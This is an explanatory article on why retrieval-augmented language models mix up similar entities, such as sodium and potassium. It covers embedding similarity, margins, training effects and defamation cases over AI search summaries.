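# Why retrieval-augmented language models confuse similar but distinct entities

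## How a retrieval-augmented model answers, and where the wrong entity enters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, answers questions in two steps. A search program fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, writes an answer from them. The method exists because a language model learns nothing new once its training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to supply information a model cannot have learned, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

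Many collections hold documents about similar things, such as two drugs of one class or two companies with nearly the same name. An entity is a particular thing that a question can be about, and entities are confusable when they share a name, have similar names, or appear in documents with nearly the same wording. A search for one entity can return a passage about another, called a wrong-entity passage. The language model may then write a wrong-entity answer, which presents a fact from that passage as a fact about the entity in the question.

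### One question, from the documents to the answer

Princeton University's web page on sodium has five sentences and fewer than a hundred words. The second sentence reads "Its melting point is 97.8 C, and it boils at 892 C." The university's page on potassium has the same five sentences in the same order, with only the name, the electron configuration and the figures changed. It gives a melting point of 63.7 °C. Both melting points are right, since Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Sodium* also gives 97.8 °C and the University of Cambridge's *Potassium* gives 336.80 kelvin, which is about 63.7 °C. Suppose that a collection contains both Princeton pages and a user asks, "What is the melting point of sodium?"

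Before the user asks the question, an indexing program cuts every document into passages, also called chunks, because whole documents are often too long to search or to give to the model. In the search service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, passages are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each shares 400 tokens with the next so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them. Either Princeton page would fit in a single passage. Other systems use smaller passages, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that developers often index the same document by sentence, paragraph and section at once.

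An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors. When the question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the retriever returns the *k* passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, as Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

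cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the question's vector is (3, 4) and the potassium page's vector is (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Length doesn't affect it, so replacing (4, 3) with (8, 6) would also give 0.96. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine.

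When the question is about sodium, a potassium page that scores 0.96 does no harm if the sodium page scores 0.97, but it ranks first if the sodium page scores 0.95.

A search method that ranks passages this way is a dense retriever. It is trained to place a question near the passage that answers it and far from passages that do not, so it can match texts that have no words in common. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the question "When did we go to the moon?" has a cosine similarity of 65% with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, which shares none of its words, and 28% with a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares several. But dense retrieval loses detail, because the embedding model has to compress a passage into one vector before it has seen any question. Shah and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck in which fine distinctions disappear.

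Keyword retrieval is an older method that matches the words themselves. In its standard form, BM25, every word of the question that also occurs in a passage adds to that passage's score. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the formula corrects for passage length. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a user who searches technical documentation for "Error code TS-999". An embedding model may return text about error codes in general, whereas BM25 looks for that exact string. BM25 also handles the sodium question well, as long as each page stays in one piece, because "sodium" occurs three times on one page and never on the other. It fails when the question and passage use different words for the same thing. Many systems therefore run both kinds of search and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues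 call a robust default.

Some systems add a reranker, a second model that takes the question and a passage together and scores the pair. It can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage, so it can detect distinctions that a single vector has lost, which should include differences in the name of an element. But it has to run once for every pair, so it is impractical for searching a whole collection. Anthropic's engineers had their first search return 150 passages and kept the 20 that the reranker scored highest.

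In the last step, the system pastes the remaining passages into the prompt next to the question, and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from both. In newer "agentic" systems, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so it may repeat these steps several times for one question.

### Where potassium enters

The wrong entity can first enter during the search. Two pages with the same wording have similar embeddings, so a small difference in score decides which one the retriever ranks first. If the system passes on only the top passage and that passage is about potassium, the generator never receives the sodium page. Passing on five or twenty passages helps, though perhaps less than expected, because in a collection with a similarly worded page for every element, the pages on lithium, rubidium and caesium compete for the same places.

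Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *TeleEmbedBench*, describe such a case from mobile network standards. Two neighbouring clauses of a test specification list the steps for a phone's initial registration with the network and for a later update of that registration. Steps 5 to 7 are the same in both, but at step 8 the network responds to the initial registration with a request to set up a context for the phone, whereas it responds to the update by accepting the registration. If a user asks for the eighth step of the initial registration, the retriever may return the clause about the update, and the generator then gives the wrong step without hedging. Gajjar and Shah offer the pair as an illustration and give no similarity scores for it, so the case explains how the error can happen but not how often it does.

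Retrieving a passage about the wrong entity need not lead to a wrong answer. If the question is about sodium and the generator receives only Princeton's potassium page, which names potassium three times, it could correctly reply that the passages contain nothing on sodium. The error reaches the user only if the generator also reports potassium's value as sodium's.

The generator is much less likely to avoid this when the passage leaves the name out. Two of the five sentences on each Princeton page begin with "Its", and one of them gives the melting point. If the indexing program splits the pages into sentences, the collection will hold two passages that differ only in their figures. The sodium passage begins "Its melting point is 97.8 C", and the potassium passage has 63.7 instead. BM25 gives them equal scores because they are the same length and share the same words with the question. A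 reranker or a generator cannot tell them apart either, because neither passage names its element, unless the system has kept the page's title with each passage.

When a long document is split into passages, it is hard to avoid separating some statements from the name of the entity they describe. A company's annual report may give the company's name at the start and write "the company" for the next hundred pages. Anthropic's example is a question about ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023, to be answered from a collection of filings with the US financial regulator. The relevant passage might read "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." Once separated from the rest of its filing, the passage identifies neither the company nor the quarter, and any number of filings could contain the same sentence.

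The system can also give potassium's melting point instead of sodium's after a successful search. Suppose the retriever returns both pages, with the sodium page first and the element's name intact on each. The generator then has two sentences of identical form with different melting points. It has to link each value to the right element, and sometimes it takes the value from the wrong page. Skipping retrieval does not remove this risk. In 2024, Anthropic advised developers to put the entire collection into the prompt if it was under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. This prevents retrieval errors, but the prompt then always includes the potassium page.

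There is some evidence that this happens in working systems. *A-RAG* (2026) presents an agentic system and reports a manual review of its first 100 wrong answers on each of two question sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts in sequence. The system used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, to generate answers. Errors in the chain of reasoning accounted for 82 of the 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue and 45 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The most common of these errors was "entity confusion", which made up 40% of them on MuSiQue and 71% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, or about a third of all the wrong answers reviewed on each set. However, this label covers every case in which the model had read a passage containing the right answer but was distracted by other information, whether or not that information concerned a similar entity.

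### Hallucination, faithfulness and correctness

Hallucination usually means a false or unsupported statement by a language model. In earlier work on translation and summarisation, it meant output that was nonsensical or departed from the source text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations in the newer sense into two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or cannot be checked against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or from the text the model was given, or contradicts itself.

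An answer can be true and still contradict the retrieved passage. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. The paper proposes calling an answer a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference. That reference may be a document, a database or the world, and it comes with a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict.

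For retrieval-augmented systems it is more useful to keep two narrower questions separate. Faithfulness is whether the retrieved text supports each statement in the answer. Correctness is whether the answer is true of the entity the user asked about, and evaluators usually test it against a reference answer. In the procedure that *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) sets out, a language model splits the answer into single statements and labels them, against the retrieved text for faithfulness and against the known right answer for correctness. (Some authors use "faithfulness" more strictly. For Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a citation is faithful only if the model really relied on the cited document when it wrote the statement.)

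The Princeton pages provide an example of each combination.

| Text the generator received | Answer about sodium | Does the text support it? | Is it true of sodium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sodium page | It melts at 97.8 °C | Yes | Yes |
| The potassium page's second sentence, without a name | "Its melting point is 63.7 C" | Yes, word for word | No |
| The whole potassium page | Sodium melts at 63.7 °C | No, the value belongs to potassium | No |
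| The whole potassium page | Sodium melts at 97.8 °C | No, the value is not on the page | Yes |
| The sodium page | Its ionic radius is 0.95 nm | Yes | No |

The last row comes from an error on the sodium page. A positive sodium ion is smaller than a sodium atom, but the page lists the ion's radius as five times the atom's, almost certainly because of a misplaced decimal point. An answer that repeats this figure is false even though it is faithful to the page and about the right entity, and a better search would not have prevented it.

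The second row shows the most deceptive kind of wrong-entity answer. The generator has copied a retrieved sentence word for word, and the sentence is true, but it describes a different element, so the user gets a melting point for sodium that is 34 degrees too low. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this answer is a hallucination if the reference is the chemistry of sodium, but not if the reference is the retrieved passage alone. An evaluation that compares the answer only with that passage will therefore give it full marks.

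## Recognising an answer about the wrong entity

The sentence "Sodium melts at 63.7 °C" is false, but it does not show what went wrong. The model may have made the figure up, or a source may contain a misprint. Only a reader who knows that potassium melts at 63.7 °C can tell from the sentence that the answer is about the wrong entity. Other readers have to find the passage the statement came from and work out which entity it describes. How hard this is depends on how the entities resemble each other.

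### Four kinds of confusable entities

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built a test set, *AmbigDocs*, from names shared by several entities. One of their examples is "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", for which a search returns documents about different people called Michael Jordan. Another is "When is ACL 2024?" ACL can stand for Austin City Limits, a music festival held on 4–6 and 11–13 October that year, or the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conference ran from 11 to 16 August. Whether the October dates are a wrong-entity answer depends on which event the user meant.

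Readers can spot this error when a detail in the answer, such as a profession, a place or a year of birth, does not fit the person they asked about. The name does not help, because it is the same in the question, the passage and the answer. If the model has merged several people into one, the details may also contradict each other. In a third example from Lee and colleagues, three judges called Day were born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island, so an answer that gives "Judge Day" two birthplaces must be about at least two of them. An answer with one birthplace and no first name may be right, but readers cannot check it without knowing which judge it concerns.

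Some entities have names that differ only by a letter, a digit or a word. Microsoft's search engine, for example, merged the biographies of Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle. Companies in the same line of business often have such similar names, as do numbered proteins such as p53, p63 and p73. The answer may repeat the user's spelling, so that the difference is visible only in the retrieved passage. Such a small difference is easy to miss by eye, so it is safer to search the passage for the exact name. A mismatch doesn't prove an error, because a page can misspell the right person's name. A second detail, such as an employer or an address, usually shows whether the passage is about the right entity.

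Sodium and potassium belong to a different group, in which the names differ but the things are of the same kind. So do two drugs of one class, such as atorvastatin and simvastatin, two neighbouring states, or two solar firms in one state. Someone who asks for sodium's melting point may get potassium's, in the right unit and of a plausible size. From the answer alone, only a reader who already has a rough idea of the true value would notice the error. A reader who checks the retrieved passage can usually spot it at once, because the passage names potassium and may not mention sodium at all. Passages that compare several entities are harder to check. A table of the alkali metals includes both names, so the reader has to make sure that the figure comes from the right row.

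The last group consists of documents written from one template, such as contracts, company filings and technical standards. A landlord might have fifty leases that differ only in the tenant, the rent and the notice period. When asked about one tenant's notice period, the system can retrieve the clause from another tenant's lease, and may then quote it word for word with a citation. The quotation and citation make the answer look more trustworthy than most, although the clause probably refers only to "the tenant". The clue is outside the clause, in the lease's title, the parties' names or the date. For the two registration procedures that Gajjar and Shah describe, the clue would be the heading above the numbered steps. Sometimes even the name matches, as when the passage comes from the right company's filing for the wrong year.

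A pair can belong to several of these groups. For example, Princeton's pages on sodium and potassium describe things of the same kind and follow the same template.

### Telling it apart from other errors

Suppose a user asks Anthropic's example question about ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023, and the correct figure is 3%. The same kind of wrong answer can have several causes, and each needs a different fix.

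| Figure in the answer | What a search for its origin turns up | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Another company's filing for the same quarter | Wrong entity |
| 7% | Nothing, in the retrieved passages or elsewhere | Invention |
| 2% | An early ACME announcement that the company later corrected | Outdated fact |
| "3% or 4%" | ACME's filing has 3%, and a news report about ACME has 4% | None, if the answer attributes each figure to its source |

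A wrong-entity answer can consist entirely of true facts, unlike the invented statements that people most often mean by "hallucination", which aren't true of any entity. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide for clients by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, makes the same distinction by listing the combination of true facts into a false statement as a separate pattern.

The two are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A language model can also take a neighbour's fact from its training data, and the fact then looks invented because it is in none of the retrieved passages. An invented figure can also look like a mix-up. Some company's revenue will have grown by 7% in that quarter, so an invented 7% will match that company's filing by chance. One matching number is therefore weak evidence of a mix-up, while a match in several unusual details is strong evidence.

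In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine language models turn short lists of facts into sentences. They used another model to label the errors, with separate labels for unsupported information, a wrong entity, and a wrong relation between the right entities. In the output of the two largest models, unsupported information and wrong entities each occurred in 0.6% to 0.7% of texts. In the output of the three smallest, unsupported information occurred in 3.6% to 12.8% of texts and wrong entities in 2.1% to 4.7%, depending on whether the model treated the facts as true, false or fictional. These figures suggest that checking only for invented content misses a sizeable share of the errors. However, the models did no retrieval, and the wrong-entity label covers any added or substituted entity, whether or not it resembles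 the right one.

An outdated fact concerns the right entity, so every name and identifier matches and only the date is wrong. It may come from an old passage that a newer one in the collection should replace, or from the model's memory even though the passage is up to date. In one of Kochelka and colleagues' tests, the input gave a deliberately false date, 2013, for the Battle of White Mountain, and the model Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Substituting memory for the text corrected the date here, but it does harm when the text is newer than the memory. Such substitution seems to be uncommon, since false input lowered the average faithfulness score across all nine models by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

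Two sources genuinely disagree when they give different values for the same entity. Princeton's sodium page, with its misplaced decimal point, disagrees with any page that gives the ion's radius correctly. A good answer reports both values or explains why one source is more reliable. But a mix-up between entities can look like a disagreement. A generator that receives both Princeton pages might write that sources put sodium's melting point between 63.7 and 97.8 °C, which would sound careful even though the lower figure is potassium's. When an answer gives a range or mentions conflicting sources, it is worth checking that all of those sources are about the same thing.

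### Three disputes over search assistants

People and companies have sued search engine companies over AI-written summaries that attributed someone else's misconduct to them. In three of these disputes, there is good evidence that the summary confused two entities, though outsiders know much more about the underlying pages in some cases than in others.

The earliest case began in July 2023, when Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran who teaches about aerospace, sued Microsoft for $25 million. Its search engine, Bing, had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bing's summary included a guilty plea to seditious conspiracy and an eighteen-year prison sentence, according to Haynes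 Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

*New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, supports the allegation, as its writer ran the search independently and got the merged biography. The summary also contained the kind of clue that can appear when nearly identical names are confused. Quinn Emanuel quotes it as beginning with "Jeffrey Battle", the convicted man's spelling, and going straight on to the educator's nickname.

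Microsoft's liability is undecided. The court sent the dispute to arbitration and suspended the lawsuit. When Haynes Boone last described the case, the docket did not show whether the arbitration had ended. No court has established which pages Bing retrieved, so part of the merged biography may have come from the model's memory.

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. Its complaint against Google (Wolf River Electric, 2025) reproduces several AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. According to these, Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that no government had ever sued the company, and that customers cancelled their contracts after seeing the claim.

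The complaint lists the four pages that Google cited for the first of these overviews. One is the attorney general's April 2022 announcement of a lawsuit against ten solar-related parties. Another is a local news report on the same lawsuit, which names Brio Energy, Bello Solar Energy, Avolta Power and Sunny Solar Utah. Wolf River says that neither page mentions it. The others are a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales. Wolf River denies that the article reports a lawsuit against it, but does not deny that the article mentions the company. Other parts of the overview cited a customer's review of Wolf River.

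The cited pages suggest that the claim is a wrong-entity answer, although Wolf River calls it a fabrication. The lawsuit was real, and four of the companies the attorney general sued sold solar panels, as Wolf River does. One of the overviews gives the right month, April 2022. Another, which Google produced for a slightly different search, dates the lawsuit to March 2024 and counts Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although Wolf River makes no loans. An attribute that the entity could not have is often the quickest sign that the text is about a different entity.

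So far these are one party's allegations about what the cited pages contain. The only ruling in the case by January 2026 was procedural. Google had moved the case to federal court, and the judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had acted too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). Wolf River had by then estimated its losses at $110 million to $210 million.

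In the third dispute, a court did look at the sources. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, asked for an injunction against Google. In January 2026, two searches for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" had produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described fraudulent practices, including surprise bills for "business listings" and "Premium Gold Packages". A publisher of books and magazines would be unlikely to sell these products.

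Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies in the overviews. The source that Google cited first, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) summarises the finding as a confusion of the publishers with other companies. The published judgment redacts all but one of those companies' names. The remaining name, "SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH", does not resemble that of the publisher's shop, Verlagshaus24, but without the others we cannot tell whether a similar name caused the confusion.

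The overviews also included an accusation that the publishers often changed names so that customers could not identify them. The court found no report of such changes between the companies on any linked page. The model may have merged several firms and then treated their different names as aliases of one. Whatever the cause, when an answer contains an unexpected alias, it is worth checking whether the name belongs to somebody else.

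Some of the material in the overviews may have come from complaints about the publishers themselves rather than other companies. Google pointed to such complaints online, including some about subscriptions that customers had paid for and not received. The proceedings were also preliminary, so the publishers only had to make their account credible. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims and rejected the rest of the application.

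In both Google cases, Google's autocomplete had suggested the search phrase, which combined a company's name with an accusation. This may help to explain the errors, because if no page connects the company with a lawsuit or a scam, the pages that best match the rest of the phrase will be about other companies. Neither court has examined this explanation. The links under an overview are not a complete record of what the model received, and Munich Regional Court I describes them only as search results that may serve as references or further reading for parts of the text.

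After the publishers complained, Google's overviews for similar searches changed, and some of them warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. The court noted that Google could have found the errors by comparing the overviews with their source pages. It ruled that the overviews were Google's own statements, not mere search results, and held Google directly responsible for them. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported on 12 June that Google would appeal.

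## Measuring and explaining why distinct entities have similar vectors

In the Google disputes, outsiders could not see how closely each search phrase matched the pages about other companies. The developers of a retrieval system can measure such matches in their own collection because they have the passages and the embedding model.

### The margin and its baseline

The measurement needs a question, the passage that answers it and a passage about a confusable entity. The developer embeds all three exactly as the live system does, including any prefix the model expects (the E5 models, for example, expect "query:" before a question), and subtracts one cosine from the other:

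margin = cos(question, right passage) − cos(question, wrong-entity passage)

A negative margin means that the wrong-entity passage ranks first. If the potassium page scores 0.96, as in the earlier example, the margin is 0.01 when the sodium page scores 0.97 and −0.01 when it scores 0.95. When a collection contains several confusable entities, the margin uses the highest-scoring wrong-entity passage, because a single one can outrank the correct passage. Adding a lithium page can therefore lower the margin or leave it unchanged.

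A positive margin may still be too small to rely on, because slightly rewording a question changes its vector, and many systems round their vectors to save space. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the larger the margin, the more rewording or rounding can change the vectors without changing the ranking.

Asking the same question about the other entity also helps. Suppose the sodium question scores 0.82 with the sodium page and 0.84 with the potassium page, while the potassium question scores 0.80 and 0.85 with the same two pages. The potassium page scores higher both times, so its wording must suit the question better whichever element the user names. Naming sodium instead of potassium reduces the potassium page's lead from 0.05 to 0.02, but not by enough to put the sodium page first.

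A cosine of 0.9 means little unless you know what cosines the same model gives unrelated texts. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) scored 1,379 sentence pairs with six widely used embedding models. People had rated the similarity of 24.5% of these pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The model all-mpnet-base-v2 gave 17.5% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, while gte-base gave 84.5% of them one that high. Pairs that gte-base scored near 0.8 had an average human rating of only about 0.2. Yet all six models ranked the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86.

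The values differ because embedding models crowd their vectors into part of the space. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally often, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0, usually within a few hundredths for vectors of 768 numbers. But the vectors often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen models, and the most extreme was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that had not been trained further to compare texts. Its vectors for two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. One of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance, and a coordinate that large dominates the dot product.

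A simplified calculation shows what a cone does to the scores. Suppose that a share *b* of every vector's squared length lies in one common direction and that only the rest depends on the text. If the remaining parts of two vectors have cosine *r*, then

cos = b + (1 − b) × r

With *b* = 0.7, two unrelated texts (*r* = 0) have a cosine of 0.7, and a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to *r* = 0.67. With *b* = 0.1, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to *r* = 0.89. The cone also shrinks margins. When *b* = 0.7, a difference of 0.10 in *r* becomes a difference of 0.03 in the cosine. A developer can estimate *b* by pairing a few hundred questions with random passages from the collection and averaging the cosines. Subtracting *b* from a cosine and dividing by 1 − *b* gives *r*, and dividing a difference between two cosines by 1 − *b* gives the difference in *r*.

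The correction doesn't change which passage ranks first. Tacheny's own remedy, an increasing function fitted to human ratings, makes scores comparable between models but cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one. Replacing the cosine with another measure doesn't help much either, at least with models trained for search. Parupudi found that nearly all the models trained to compare texts spread their variance evenly. For models with evenly spread variance, the best alternative to the cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by an average of only 0.001. For those with unevenly spread variance, mostly plain language models, the average improvement was 0.055.

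### Experiments with nearly identical texts

Crowding raises all scores, so it cannot explain why the potassium page scores higher than a page about medieval law on a question about sodium. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested embedding search on texts that are almost the same. Its benchmark has 40 short documents about drugs, divided into ten groups of four, with a cosine similarity of 0.977 between documents in the same group. The search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time.

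Guessing within a group of four would be right 25% of the time. If the benchmark has one question per document, 20% is 8 right answers out of 40, while guessing would average 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the embeddings did no better than guessing within a group.

However, the documents are not always about different entities. In the paper's examples, a 2019 phase 1 trial, a 2020 phase 2 trial and a 2021 phase 3 trial all show that the drug erlotinib inhibits the protein EGFR, at concentrations of 10, 20 and 50 nanomolar respectively. Because the drug and protein are the same in all three, retrieving the wrong document would give the right drug a concentration from the wrong trial, much as a search can return the right company's filing for the wrong year. Matching the questions' key terms against those of the documents raised the success rate to 100%, so the questions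 contained enough information to identify the right document.

The same paper reports a contrary result from a larger collection, in which each fact gave the activity of one numbered compound against one numbered target, such as DRG-0042 against TGT-017. Ordinary embedding search, followed by an answer from Claude Sonnet, made no errors even with 10,000 facts. Zahn and Chana attribute this to the distinctive codes. But the test was also more lenient, since the right fact only had to be among the first five results. It also used at most 30 questions for each collection size.

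*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) describes a pattern in collections of closely related tables that is similar to the one in the 40 documents. Dense retrievers usually found the right group of tables, but their rate of picking the table that answered the question was often close to chance.

If two passages' vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.977, the margin between their scores can be at most about 0.21. The margin is the dot product of the question's vector, also of length 1, with the difference between the passages' vectors, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference, √(2 − 2 × 0.977). It reaches this maximum when the question's vector points along the difference. The model more likely places the question's vector close to the direction the two passages share, where the margin is near zero.

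Developers can detect when a search returns passages with very similar vectors, even without knowing which passage is right. Zahn and Chana averaged the cosine similarities between the vectors of the passages each search returned. The average was 0.90 for questions about the near-identical documents and 0.47 for questions from SciFact, a standard test set of scientific claims.

Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026), in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, measured margins between records of businesses and people. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same real-world thing, so they used a reference record in place of the question. In one example, the reference is Horizon Technologies Limited at Suite 4, 28 King Street, London. The matching record abbreviates this to "Horizon Technologies Ltd" at "Ste 4, 28 King St", and the non-matching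 record has the full company name but an address in Manchester. The researchers tested two common embedding models on 2,000 such triples, before and after training the models further on 6,130 other triples.

| Model | Margin of at least 0.10 | At least 0.20 | At least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Base, before | 60.85% | 41.85% | 15.25% |
| BGE Base, after | 98.60% | 96.85% | 92.70% |
| MiniLM, before | 64.25% | 49.35% | 37.85% |
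| MiniLM, after | 93.10% | 88.95% | 83.10% |

Before the extra training, more than a third of the triples had a margin below 0.10 with each model. The right record may still have come first in some of them, because a margin of 0.05 is positive. The fixed thresholds make the two models hard to compare. Their results are within four percentage points of each other at 0.10, but BGE Base does much worse at 0.30. That gap may partly reflect the models' different score scales, since 41.8% of BGE Base's scores reached 0.8 in Tacheny's test, against 26.9% of MiniLM's.

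The improvement after training may also include a change of scale, but it is too large to be only that. Vectors of the same size can therefore separate such records far better than they do by default. But the records were synthetic, and the gain on a company's real customer records could be smaller. Although no test entity appeared in the training data, the same templates and kinds of abbreviation did.

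### Why the vectors are so similar

Most embedding models start out as language models, which learn to predict missing or following words. This training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "sodium" and "potassium" both fit a sentence about a soft, silvery metal that reacts with water. To score a candidate word, a typical language model takes the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. Two words that are about equally likely in almost every context must have nearly the same dot product with almost every context vector, so their own vectors can differ little in the directions that affect prediction. Only contexts that favour one word, such as table salt for sodium or bananas for potassium, push the vectors apart. Two drugs of the same class may have even fewer such contexts.

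Developers then train the model for search, usually with a contrastive loss. This is a number that falls as the question moves closer to its right passage than to a set of wrong passages, called negatives. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, use a standard version:

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the question's similarity to the right passage, each s⁻ is its similarity to one of the negatives, and τ is a constant that Killingback and colleagues set to 0.02 for one family of models. If the right passage scores 0.80, a negative about medieval law that scores 0.30 adds almost nothing to the loss, because exp(−0.50/0.02) is about 0.00000000001. A potassium page that scores 0.79 adds about 0.47, because exp(−0.01/0.02) is 0.61 and ln 1.61 is 0.47. Training would therefore push the potassium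 page away strongly, but only if it is among the negatives.

In training, a passage about one entity rarely serves as a negative for a question about a similar entity. The usual negatives are the passages that belong to the other questions in the same training batch. For one family of models, Killingback and colleagues used about 500,000 questions, batches of 128 and 50 passes through the data. If the batches are random, two particular questions have only about a 1.3% chance of ever appearing in the same batch. These models also learned from seven harder passages per question, through a second loss. Random negatives teach a model to separate broad topics, as Shah and colleagues explain, but a model trained only on them misses finer distinctions. Developers can choose harder negatives deliberately, as Narayana and colleagues did.

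Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculated how little standard training rewards a fine distinction in models that match images with captions. These models often cannot tell the correct caption for a picture of a red car beside a blue dog from one that swaps the two colours. Lo compared a scorer that gets the colours right with one that does not track which colour belongs to which object. The second has a higher loss, by at most *p* × ln 2 plus a term that is tiny when different scenes are easy to tell apart. Here *p* is the proportion of training comparisons in which the wrong caption has the same words as the right one. If *p* is one in a thousand, *p* × ln 2 is less than 0.0007. Lo did not study text search, but the same arithmetic should apply to a model that does not distinguish sodium from potassium.

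Text retrievers can miss other small but decisive differences. No film can satisfy both "films set in Libya and Tunisia" and "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia", yet *LogiCoL* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the similarity scores for queries of these two forms after ordinary training with negatives from the same batch. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested short queries for entities or events mentioned in image captions. Adding keywords to the training data helped the model pick out these details but could make it worse at representing the caption's overall meaning.

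The embedding model also has to combine many vectors into one. It first computes a vector for each token of the passage. Killingback and colleagues then average these vectors, a step called mean pooling:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

A name that takes up three of a hundred tokens has little weight in such an average. Lo's analysis includes a simplified case in which a text consists of *k* parts, represented by vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The model adds the vectors and scales the sum back to length 1. Replacing one part then gives a text whose cosine with the original is

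cos = 1 − g/k

where *g* is 1 minus the cosine between the old part and the new one. For a page with 20 equal parts, replacing "sodium" with something unrelated (g = 1) gives a cosine of 0.95. If the vectors for "sodium" and "potassium" have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, *g* is only 0.3 and the two pages have a cosine of 0.985. The effects of similar contexts and of pooling therefore multiply.

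The formula exaggerates the dilution for real models, because each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text. On the full sodium page, the vector for "Its" in "Its melting point" can carry information about sodium, so the name can affect the average through more than its own three occurrences. Some models use the vector of one special token instead of an average, but they still fit the whole passage into one vector. Others keep a vector for every token. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) cites a theoretical study in which models that average a set of vectors performed worse than models that keep the set.

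However, changing only the names in a text can noticeably change its vector. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, took short summaries of films and books and made twenty versions of each by changing the names of people and countries. The plots stayed the same, but the average cosine similarity between versions was only 0.68 to 0.89, depending on which of 14 models produced the vectors. They also give an example with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. Thirteen of the 14 models placed this story closer to one in which Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it than to one in which Jelani feeds it.

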